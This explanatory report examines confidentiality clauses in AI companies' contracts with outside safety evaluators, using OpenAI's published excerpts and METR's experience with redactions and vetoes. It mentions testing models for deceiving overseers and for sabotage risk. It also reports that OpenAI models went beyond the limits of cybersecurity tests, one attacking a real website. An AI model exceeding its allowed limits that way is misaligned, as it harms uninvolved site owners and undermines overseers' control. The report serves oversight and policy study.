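# Confidentiality Clauses and the Safety Findings of Outside AI Evaluators

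## How outside evaluations and their confidentiality clauses work

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build the most capable AI models let outsiders test those models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, skill at hacking, or a tendency to deceive the people in charge. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that the company does not employ and that uses access the public lacks to test its models or review its safety work. A safety finding is anything the evaluator learns that bears on whether a model, or the company's handling of it, is dangerous.

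Before getting access, the evaluator usually signs a contract with a confidentiality clause, which is a promise to keep certain information secret and use it only for the job. Businesses of every kind make such promises, often in a separate nondisclosure agreement (NDA). These usually protect something the company already had, such as a recipe or a customer list. But in an evaluation, the most sensitive information may be what the evaluator produces, and the clause may cover that too.

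### Who does the testing, and with what access

Many evaluators are private organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce specialise in AI, SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Governments also have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that both government bodies and three private labs had tested its o3 model, and that it had given outside assessors early versions as well as final launch candidates.

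Individual experts also take part. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, however harmful. They then scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Other outsiders do methodology reviews, in which they read about the company's own experiments and recommend changes without running tests themselves. OpenAI used such a review when it deliberately retrained its open model gpt-oss to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Reviewers see drafts and learn which advice the company took, while testers mostly learn about the model.

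Evaluators' access varies widely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into model access, information about the model, and time. With "black-box" access, the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its output. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. "White-box" access opens up everything, including the ability to retrain the model. The time allowed can be very short, as when Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

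In autumn 2026 some evaluators moved into the companies' offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and in November OpenAI took on four organisations as embedded assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

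Deeper access also makes the same confidentiality clause cover more. An evaluator who spends four days querying a model learns little beyond its answers. If the evaluator works in the developer's offices, a clause covering "everything learned" also applies to what they hear about missed deadlines, overruled objections and abandoned tests.

### Why companies ask for secrecy first

Some of the reasons for confidentiality are good. Anthropic says that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues give more specific reasons. An evaluator who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get past them. Word probabilities can be enough to work out a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry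 know-how from one to another. Even Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who want much more outside scrutiny, hold in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential.

Charnock and colleagues also list damage to the company's reputation if worrying behaviour became public. A leaked filter bypass helps attackers, but a leaked test result may only embarrass the company, and may be something the public needs to know. A broad clause covers both kinds of information, which are also hard to separate in practice. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*) that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions.

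The company has most of the bargaining power because it owns the model and can choose another evaluator or none. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" in the absence of uniform rules, and Brundage and colleagues note that the terms of these one-off contracts rarely become public. Government testing is not clearly more open. By 1 August 2026, the White House had finished a framework for voluntary federal reviews of advanced models, but according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, officials would not comment on whether they planned to publish it.

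Evaluators have a reason to accept some secrecy, because a company that distrusts the confidentiality clause can share less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research already lets OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Safeguards can ease the problem somewhat by leaving less for the contract to protect. For example, the evaluator can work through an interface that never exposes the model's internals, or read documents in a supervised room.

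### The clause, part by part

Most of a confidentiality clause depends on how it defines "Confidential Information." The definition can cover only documents stamped "Confidential," or only listed items such as model weights, training data and customer names. A catch-all definition covers everything the company discloses and everything the evaluator learns, even if it is unmarked, unlisted or not actually secret. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 contain a very broad definition that includes the evaluator's own work product, which is whatever the evaluator makes under the contract, such as results, transcripts and reports.

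**Exclusions** then narrow the definition of confidential information. They usually cover information that is public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, that a third party rightfully supplied, or that the evaluator developed independently. The evaluator often has to prove that an exclusion applies. These exclusions depend on where the information came from or who else has it, not on how dangerous it is, so a finding is not excluded just because lives may depend on it.

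An evaluator has two duties regarding information that remains confidential. The more familiar is **non-disclosure**. The second, **non-use**, is easier to overlook and bars the evaluator from using the information for any purpose outside the contract. Suppose an evaluator discovers a trick that makes one company's model drop its safeguards. Trying the same trick on a rival's model could breach the duty of non-use, even if the evaluator never told anyone about the trick.

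**Permitted disclosures** are exceptions to the duty of secrecy for certain recipients or purposes. Typically, the evaluator may tell its lawyers and those of its staff who need to know. Most clauses also allow compelled disclosure, meaning disclosure required by a law, subpoena or court order. They commonly require the evaluator to warn the company first so that the company can ask a court to limit what is disclosed. Permission for compelled disclosure does not cover an evaluator who voluntarily reports a concern to a regulator.

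**Publication review** lets the company read any text before it is published. The company may have the right only to comment or the right to approve, and a company whose approval is required can block publication by doing nothing. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. According to Reuters, evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish, while those in the upper two do not, though the company can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public. Review also delays publication, and the delay can have a safety purpose. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a period for fixing problems before the findings are published.

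Some recent agreements let the evaluator explain publicly the conditions and limits under which it worked, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This is useful because readers learn that something is missing, even though they don't learn what it is.

The remaining parts of the clause attract less attention. **Duration** may be a fixed number of years, often with trade secrets protected for as long as they stay secret. Even a two-year term, which is short for a chemical formula, can outlast the use of an AI model, so the evaluator may be free to publish a finding only when it no longer matters. **Return of materials** obliges the evaluator to return or delete what it holds when the work ends, so an evaluator who later gains the right to speak may have no transcripts to support its account. **Remedies** are what the company can seek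 after a breach, either money or an injunction, which is a court order to stop. The company can also decline to invite the evaluator back, which the clause may not mention but a small nonprofit may fear most.

### Three ways to let one fact out

A carve-out is any provision that exempts some information or some disclosures from confidentiality. It takes one of three forms. To see how they differ, suppose an evaluator learns that the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents did not work for two days.

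| Form | Sample wording | Who may hear about the filter | What the evaluator still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, inside the definition | "Confidential Information does not include failures of safety filters." | Anyone | No secrecy about this fact |
| Permitted disclosure, inside the duty of secrecy | "Evaluator may disclose failures of safety filters to the UK AI Security Institute." | The institute | Secrecy towards everyone else, non-use, and every other term of the contract |
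| Override clause, standing apart | "Nothing in this agreement prevents Evaluator from reporting a suspected breach of law to a government agency." | Any government agency, if the failure looks like a breach of law | Secrecy towards everyone else |

The exclusion is the form most generous to the evaluator, and it has the most obvious danger. Under the sample wording, the evaluator could tell a newspaper about the filter's failure on the first day, while the filter is still not working.

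The permitted disclosure avoids that, but another clause in the contract can undermine it. If the contract also requires the company's written approval "prior to any disclosure", the company can argue that the evaluator needs approval before writing to the institute, because the permission relaxed only the duty of secrecy and not the approval rule. An override clause defeats this argument because it prevails over the whole contract. The exclusion defeats it only if the approval rule is limited to Confidential Information and does not cover everything the evaluator wants to release.

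The phrase "breach of law" is a weakness in the sample override. If no law required the filter, its failure was not a breach of law, and the confidentiality clause still binds the evaluator. A drafter could write "danger to the public" instead, but that would lead to arguments about what counts as danger.

### Five findings to test a clause on

The five findings below are invented to make it easier to compare clauses, court rulings and statutes on the same facts. In each case, the evaluator has signed a contract with a catch-all definition of confidential information.

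- **Finding A.** An unreleased model gives dangerous help, say with a step in making a biological weapon that usually defeats amateurs. Nobody outside the company and the evaluator can check this.
- **Finding B.** The released model does the same. Any customer could in principle find it out, but the evaluator found it while working under the contract.
- **Finding C.** An internal draft shows that the company changed a risk threshold, the level of danger at which it had planned to hold a model back, shortly before launch. The evaluator did not produce this information, and it appears only in a company document. Something milder happened in 2025, when METR (2025) dropped a reference to an earlier draft of a paper because OpenAI considers pre-release drafts confidential.
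- **Finding D.** The evaluator made an urgent recommendation and the company did not act on it. The advice is the evaluator's own work, while the inaction is a fact about the company.
- **Finding E.** The evaluator's test results contradict what the company told a regulator. Here the company may have broken the law, and there is an obvious official to tell.

There is a real safety argument for keeping A secret, because a detailed account of the dangerous help might itself be dangerous. That argument is weak for C and D, which are about decisions and contain no harmful instructions. Yet the catch-all definition initially treats all five alike.

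### The White House accord and its deadlines

These terms will soon matter to more companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later government statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same thing, and oversight by the board of directors. The accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

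The accord itself set no deadlines. Those came on 3 December, after the companies met with the government's AI task force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the January date, each will also "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

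Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the company. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment, under which an independent committee of the board will "oversee and receive reports" from the internal teams and from the internal and external auditors, and will make sure the company fixes what they find. The committee is a sensible recipient for finding D, where the board may not know that managers ignored a warning, but a less reassuring one for finding E. The commitment names no government agency as a recipient and does not mention the public.

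The four commitments and the reported December deadlines also don't address confidentiality, publication or redaction. The public information on those subjects comes from individual companies. Anthropic has described its tiers, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on publication, disclosure periods and disputes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presents that programme as support for its commitments under the accord. Transluce, one of the four assessors, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under those terms, the safety committee of OpenAI's board gets the full findings, but the public version must leave out results on models that exist only inside the company. Finding A would therefore reach the committee but not the public. The accord would not prevent another signatory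 from hiring its auditor by 31 December on terms that treat the other four findings the same way.

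## What published evaluator contracts say

OpenAI appears to be the only large AI developer that has published wording from its contracts with outside evaluators. Anthropic and Transluce have described their terms, but a dispute would depend on the exact wording. In November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts, about 600 words in all, at the end of a post on external testing. Two use "Supplier" for the evaluator and have the same other defined terms, so they probably come from the same kind of contract (the supplier form). The other uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" and probably comes from a different kind (the researcher form).

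### What the supplier form makes confidential

The general definition covers any information about OpenAI, including its finances, customers, technology and research, that the company discloses or that the evaluator gets access to while doing the work. It is broad enough to include an overheard remark. It also covers the evaluator's work product and the terms of the contract itself.

Including the work product matters most, because the evaluator must then hold its own results "in strict confidence" and use them only to perform services for OpenAI. Under the publication excerpt, either the evaluator "retains" the right to use the results for research or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. OpenAI can license back only what it owns, so it probably owns the results under some of these contracts. An evaluator that published its own report without permission might then face a copyright claim as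 well as a breach of contract claim.

The publication excerpt adds a category for OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work product that came from using them. It is unclear why, since the general definition already covers all work product. An evaluator's lawyer could argue that the drafters singled out non-public models because they wanted to leave results on public ones unrestricted. OpenAI has the better argument on the text, because the words "without limitation" mark the category as an example.

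OpenAI's account of its own practice is more generous. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the deployed model independently, but that they need approval to publish pre-release results. "Independently" may well mean outside the contract, in which case this permission wouldn't cover an evaluator who tests a released model as part of a paid job.

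The general definition has three of the four usual exclusions, and the one for independent development is missing from the excerpt. Although any customer could discover that a released model helps with a weapon, the "public domain" exclusion doesn't cover that fact until somebody publishes it.

### Approval is a second lock

The supplier form lets the evaluator make noncommercial use of its work product for research, academic publication and education. The use must not disclose Confidential Information without OpenAI's prior written agreement, and the evaluator must submit the text and get OpenAI's written approval before "any publication or disclosure".

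The last condition applies even when nothing in the text is confidential. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model reveals other users' passwords, and a journalist then finds and publishes the same flaw. Because the flaw is now public, the exclusion applies and the evaluator may discuss the journalist's story. The evaluator's account of its own tests still needs approval because it is work product.

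If the general definition of Confidential Information applies, it includes the work product, so the rule against disclosure also covers publishing any of it. The evaluator would then need permission each time it published, despite its nominal right to publish.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit the company to those reasons. It also doesn't set a deadline, require an explanation for a refusal, or treat silence as consent. Under OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, by contrast, a supplier needs the company's consent to weaken its disaster-recovery plans, but that consent "will not be unreasonably withheld". The publication excerpt opens with an omission mark, so similar words could appear in a part of the contract that OpenAI left out.

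OpenAI often approves publication. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that came out after its review. The list can't show what the company refused or what evaluators removed to get approval, though METR has described some of its experience.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports describe the version tested, its safeguards, the tools and computing budget it had, and the checks for misleading scores. The recommendation is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Nearly all of those details are either information about OpenAI's technology or the evaluator's work product, so an evaluator working under the supplier form would need OpenAI's approval to follow the playbook.

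### The researcher form

The researcher excerpt starts partway through a contract, with a list of exceptions to "the foregoing" duty of secrecy. The excerpt includes neither that duty nor the definition of "Proprietary Information." The exceptions are broader than those in the supplier form.

The confidentiality duty ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets. The end date is clear for a document that OpenAI handed over on a known date, but not for test results, which OpenAI never disclosed to the evaluator. OpenAI could also argue that results on an unreleased model are a trade secret.

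**Public versions.** A researcher doesn't need approval to publish results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available, as long as the publication is noncommercial research or academic work. The researcher needs OpenAI's written approval to publish other results.

**Independent development.** The confidentiality duty does not cover information that the evaluator developed without using OpenAI's, provided the people who developed it had no access to any of OpenAI's proprietary information. A large consultancy could meet this condition by keeping two teams apart, but at a nonprofit with ten researchers, everyone who could repeat the test may already have seen some of that proprietary information.

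**Compelled disclosure.** The evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires. It must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and to get confidential treatment or a protective order, and it must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. How far the permission extends beyond subpoenas and court orders depends on how courts interpret "required by law".

The exception for public versions applies to information "included in" a publication, so on its face it does not cover a private letter. An evaluator who found a dangerous flaw in a released model could publish an article about it, but would have no express permission to warn a regulator privately first. Once the article was out, the information would be public and the evaluator could send it to anyone. Publishing first is worse for safety, since a private warning would give the company time to fix the flaw before attackers read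 about it.

### Versions that are never released

Both forms treat results on public models more favorably, so the definition of a public model matters. The supplier form decides whether a model is public as of the date the evaluator proposes to publish, so a model that was secret during testing is no longer a "Non-Public Model" if it has been released by then. But the definition includes "versions and snapshots", and releasing a later snapshot doesn't make an earlier one public. The researcher form expressly excludes results from unreleased versions from its exception.

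Evaluators can often learn the most about danger from versions that customers never get. OpenAI gives evaluators early checkpoints (copies saved during training), models with fewer safeguards, and helpful-only models. A company would not normally release a helpful-only model, but its answers may be the best available evidence of what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards. Under the supplier form, those answers remain classed as output of a non-public model indefinitely.

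If OpenAI made even a small change to a final candidate between testing and release, it could argue that the tested snapshot never became public. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind reported "very minor fine-tuning changes" between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro it tested and the one it released. Most people would probably call two such versions the same model, but neither form specifies how much a model must change to count as a new version.

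If a company withholds a model because it judges the model too dangerous to release, the model stays non-public and the evaluator's results on it stay restricted, subject to the two-year limit in the researcher form. Secrecy is most defensible in this case, but this is also when some authority most needs to know what the evaluator found.

The company might tell an authority itself, but its own policy may not require it to. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a written policy of notifying outside authorities when a model exceeds their own limit for unacceptable risk, even if they don't release the model. OpenAI said it had none. Google DeepMind said it aims to share information with governments where appropriate, subject to confidentiality. In the institute's earlier *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic mentioned notifying the US government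 when a model needs its ASL-3 safeguards (a stricter set of protections) or higher. These answers describe company policy, and a statute may require more.

### The five findings under both forms

The table shows what the evaluator could publish, assuming that the researcher form's missing definition is as broad as the supplier form's.

| Finding | Supplier form | Researcher form |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Dangerous help from an unreleased model | Confidential both as work product and as output of a non-public model. Needs permission and approval. | Needs approval for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret. Release of the same version probably frees it. |
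| **B.** The same help from a released model | Confidential as work product. Needs permission and approval. | Free to publish in noncommercial research. |
| **C.** A changed risk threshold in an internal draft | Confidential as information about the company. Needs permission and approval. | Needs approval for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret. |
| **D.** An urgent recommendation that the company ignored | The advice is work product and the inaction is information about the company. Both need permission and approval. | The advice is free if it results from tests of a public version. The inaction is restricted like C. |
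| **E.** Results that contradict what the company told a regulator | Confidential as work product. Needs permission and approval. | Free if the results come from a public version. Otherwise restricted like A. |

The supplier form treats all five the same. The researcher form separates them by whether the public can use the version tested. That test is easy to apply but has little to do with how harmful publication would be. It allows B to be published at once, even if the report includes the hazardous details and the company hasn't fixed the problem. It restricts C for at least two years, although C contains nothing hazardous.

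An evaluator could disclose part of D by retesting. If the ignored recommendation was about a flaw in a public product, the evaluator could test the current public version and publish that the flaw is still there. Readers would learn about the flaw but not that the company had received a warning, and the warning may matter more for judging the company.

For E, neither form expressly lets the evaluator approach the regulator that received the misleading statement. The researcher form lets the evaluator answer a subpoena, but a regulator has no reason to send one if it believes the company.

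### What the excerpts leave out

None of the three excerpts contains a carve-out for regulators or whistleblowers, but OpenAI's contracts may still have one. OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative" and took them from more than one agreement. An override clause is deliberately kept separate from the confidentiality clause, so a selection of passages about confidentiality and publication could easily omit it. The supplier form's excerpt also omits compelled disclosure, a provision so common that it may well be elsewhere in the contract.

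Evaluators can't easily tell the public whether their contracts protect reports to regulators, because the supplier form makes the contract's terms confidential. The three published excerpts became public through no fault of the evaluators, but the other terms are not public. An evaluator whose contract did protect such reports might need OpenAI's permission to say so.

OpenAI's security measures for suppliers may also bind evaluators. They apply to every "Supplier" that provides services under a contract that incorporates them, though OpenAI doesn't say whether evaluators' contracts do. If they do, an evaluator must tell OpenAI within 48 hours about any actual or suspected unauthorised disclosure of OpenAI's data. If an employee sent test transcripts to a regulator without permission, the evaluator might therefore have to report that disclosure to OpenAI.

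When the contract ends, OpenAI can also require the supplier to return or delete OpenAI's data, except for copies the law requires the supplier to keep. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators can ask it not to retain their queries and the model's answers, where technically feasible. This protects the evaluator's methods, but if the evaluator later has to delete its own copy, no transcript remains to settle a disagreement about what the model did.

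The terms may have changed since November 2025. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular each told OpenAI that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. In Irregular's case, a configuration error connected the test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) said it would review its approach to outside testing, including how evaluators report and escalate incidents, but published no new contract wording. The 2025 excerpts do not expressly permit an evaluator to warn a website's owner that a model attacked the site during a test.

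### How ordinary customers compare

OpenAI's standard contract for businesses defines confidential information much more narrowly. The May 2025 *OpenAI Services Agreement* treats information as confidential only if one party discloses it to the other, and either the discloser identifies it as confidential or the recipient should have "reasonably understood" that it was. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* use the same test. Both contracts protect the customer's secrets as well as OpenAI's, exclude information that the recipient develops independently, and allow disclosure that the law requires.

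A customer owns the answers it gets from the model, and OpenAI must protect them as the customer's Confidential Information. The supplier form does almost the reverse, requiring an evaluator who gets the same answer from a non-public model to protect it as OpenAI's.

If an evaluator worked under the customer's definition, findings B and E would mostly fall outside it, because OpenAI did not disclose the test results to the evaluator. So would the evaluator's own advice in D. The internal draft in C would remain confidential, since anyone would understand that a company doesn't want its drafts shared. A is harder to classify, because the evaluator would own the model's answers but should reasonably understand that a secret model's abilities are confidential. Early access alone does not change the test for confidentiality. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, disclaim warranties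 for alpha, preview and early-access features but add no secrecy rule for them.

The May 2025 agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". If the dangerous help in finding B appears only after a trick that defeats the safeguards, a customer who reproduces it may breach the contract, even though no confidentiality rule stops the customer from publishing the result. Customers also need written permission to make public statements about their relationship with OpenAI.

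OpenAI's terms are closer to the supplier form when a customer does something closer to an evaluator's job. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, a customer may audit how OpenAI handles its data, at the customer's own expense and no more than once a year. The results are OpenAI's Confidential Information, so OpenAI controls who else may read them. OpenAI therefore applies a similar rule to audits of a service already on sale as it does to evaluators' work product on unreleased models.

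OpenAI will also adapt the clause when a customer's legal position requires it. A version for US government buyers, which the General Services Administration approved in April 2026, keeps the confidentiality duties and adds that freedom-of-information law may force an agency to release material OpenAI considers confidential. The agency must first give OpenAI a reasonable chance to review the request and object. This exception accommodates a law that the agency can't waive. A drafter could use the same structure for an evaluator that has a legal duty to report.

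### A government agreement with no secrecy for results

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests chatbots that companies submit to its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). NIST's published *Data Transfer Agreement* for the programme treats as proprietary only the software that connects NIST to the chatbot and the credentials for using it. The agreement classes the chatbot's answers as "Non-Proprietary Data".

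Once a contractor has removed personal details, NIST can choose to publish those answers, the conversation logs, the assessors' scores and its own analysis. The agreement gives the company no right to review or approve the publication. The company can withdraw on thirty days' notice, but NIST keeps the right to use every answer it collected before the withdrawal took effect.

The agreement also contains an override clause, which preserves employees' existing legal rights to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints. Employees may report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if no law has been broken. The clause creates no new rights and mainly helps government employees, so a private evaluator that copied it word for word might find that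 the underlying statutes do not protect its own staff.

ARIA is much less risky for companies than the evaluations that OpenAI's excerpts govern. The agreement's three scenarios are about television spoilers, meal planning and finding a route. The company runs the chatbot on its own servers and NIST reaches it through an interface, so NIST never sees an internal draft like the one in finding C. The parties agree that the tests are not for oversight or certification. The agreement shows that a contract can leave results outside the definition of confidential information and still protect the company's software, but it is weak evidence that a company would accept the same terms for a biological-weapons test of an unreleased model.

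### Other developers and government testers

Google DeepMind, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute appear to have published no comparable contract text. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a research partnership with the UK institute that includes access to proprietary models and data as well as "joint reports and publications". A joint report normally needs both parties' agreement, and the announcement leaves open whether the institute may publish alone if Google DeepMind objects.

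Anthropic's public answers also include few contract terms. When the Future of Life Institute asked about external testing in 2025, the company referred to its system cards (the documents it publishes with each model) and its transparency website. These sources can show which findings became public, but not what the evaluator had the right to say.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI gave the Future of Life Institute the most generous answer on publication. It selected four arrangements, including publication without prior approval after release and a promise to reproduce an evaluator's report without redactions. But it also selected publication after company review, and it declined to name its evaluators. It wrote that it "intends" to share its model with them, so the generous terms may have described future contracts. xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, so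 it had no evaluator's contract to disclose.

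## What happened to findings in actual evaluations

The contract wording OpenAI published would let it block almost any report an evaluator writes. Most of what the public knows about how companies use such powers comes from one evaluator, METR, which usually explains the terms it worked under.

### The 2023 pilots

METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, where it ran pilot tests of early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, both under NDAs. METR later wrote that it had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect release decisions, and METR asked people not to think of the work as an audit.

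OpenAI disclosed the main weakness of the tests in its GPT-4 system card. ARC could not retrain the model and never had access to the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. If OpenAI had left this out, METR would have had no right to disclose it. Under these terms, findings A to E would all have had the same outcome, because the evaluator could report them only to the company.

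### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

By August 2025 METR was publishing its own reports on OpenAI's models, after OpenAI had reviewed them. When readers on the forum LessWrong asked about the GPT-5 report, METR's Lucas Sato said METR had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

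The checklist is a set of questions for the company about things an evaluator can't test, such as whether training gave the model a reason to hide its reasoning. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR said OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. The redactions therefore removed the exact wording of evidence METR had relied on. This didn't change METR's conclusion, but it left readers with less to check the conclusion against.

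The same thing happened more visibly in METR's November 2025 report on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It projected a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, and treated 20 hours as a conservative upper limit. The projection included a guess that OpenAI had similarly capable models in-house 60 days before release. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit. METR published the guess and the limit, but said of the evidence only that OpenAI had "shared confidential information related to our assumptions".

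That report also says that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions about risk alone, and METR says the review didn't change those conclusions. An informal understanding like this works as long as both sides want to keep working together. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

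### The comparison missing from the gpt-oss review

The one deletion that METR has described in detail comes from its October 2025 review of OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss. From the start, OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned better ways of drawing out or testing dangerous abilities, and would take no more than 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. OpenAI counted 9 as adopted. METR counted 8, plus an urgent one that it classed as partially addressed, which probably explains the difference.

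That partially addressed recommendation was to set clear criteria for when a model reaches "High" capability, one of the danger levels in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory protocols. If "High" means beating the experts on all four, a few points on ProtocolQA decide a model's classification, but they may not if OpenAI weighs all the evidence together.

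OpenAI told METR that it uses "a holistic process". METR raised the point again after OpenAI published its paper on the experiments, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

In its write-up, METR originally compared the published paper with an earlier draft that OpenAI had shown reviewers. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential. METR called the removal a material edit but said its conclusions and takeaways did not change.

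Readers lost evidence about whether OpenAI's account of its own standard had changed. Pre-registration is useful because it stops a company from changing its criteria after seeing the results. If the draft described the criteria differently, OpenAI may have changed them, or it may just have described the same criteria more clearly. The comparison might have helped readers tell which. Without it, they can't tell whether the difference counted for or against OpenAI, and METR's "partially addressed" has less visible support.

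OpenAI's reason for the deletion was that the text was a draft, and nothing in METR's description suggests that it was hazardous. This makes the case a mild version of finding C. A catch-all definition is also hardest to justify on safety grounds in cases like this, because it would cover a draft paragraph about how OpenAI grades its models as well as a draft recipe for a nerve agent.

But OpenAI approved a post with a footnote describing the deletion and the reason for it, so readers who care about the thresholds know that a relevant draft exists and can ask OpenAI for it. Something close to finding D also reached the public, because METR could report that OpenAI had adopted only about half of its advice, and OpenAI explained in its model card which recommendations it had applied and why.

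### Anthropic's unused veto

Anthropic has used METR differently, to review risk reports that Anthropic writes itself. In the first of these, in 2025, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own to sabotage important work. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without its redactions, and asked METR to say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that they were. METR had also recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted material about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models. In response, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in training compute, but did not disclose the estimate publicly.

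This takes little effort and makes secrecy more credible, because someone outside the company has read the hidden text and can vouch for it. But although METR published its checklist questions, it couldn't publish Anthropic's answers. The method also depends on the company writing a report, so it wouldn't help with a finding that the company left out of every version.

METR dropped some of its criticisms because Anthropic had fixed the problems in its report. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because of these fixes. A review should lead to such improvements, but as a result, readers saw a better argument than the one Anthropic had started with.

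In May 2026, METR published two reviews of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The first assessed the text as METR had received it, and the second allowed for the corrections METR expected. METR told readers to rely on the first (METR, 2026).

The section claimed, based mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% gave the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one participant had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

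The miscounted answer is a small-scale version of finding E, except that the inaccurate statement was in a public report. METR published this finding even though, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had a general right to veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and it had allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. That permission probably mattered more than it seems, because a veto is harder to use when people are waiting for the document. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto and let companies review only for redactions.

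### Four companies without a veto

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. None of the four had the right to approve the public report. METR showed them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response.

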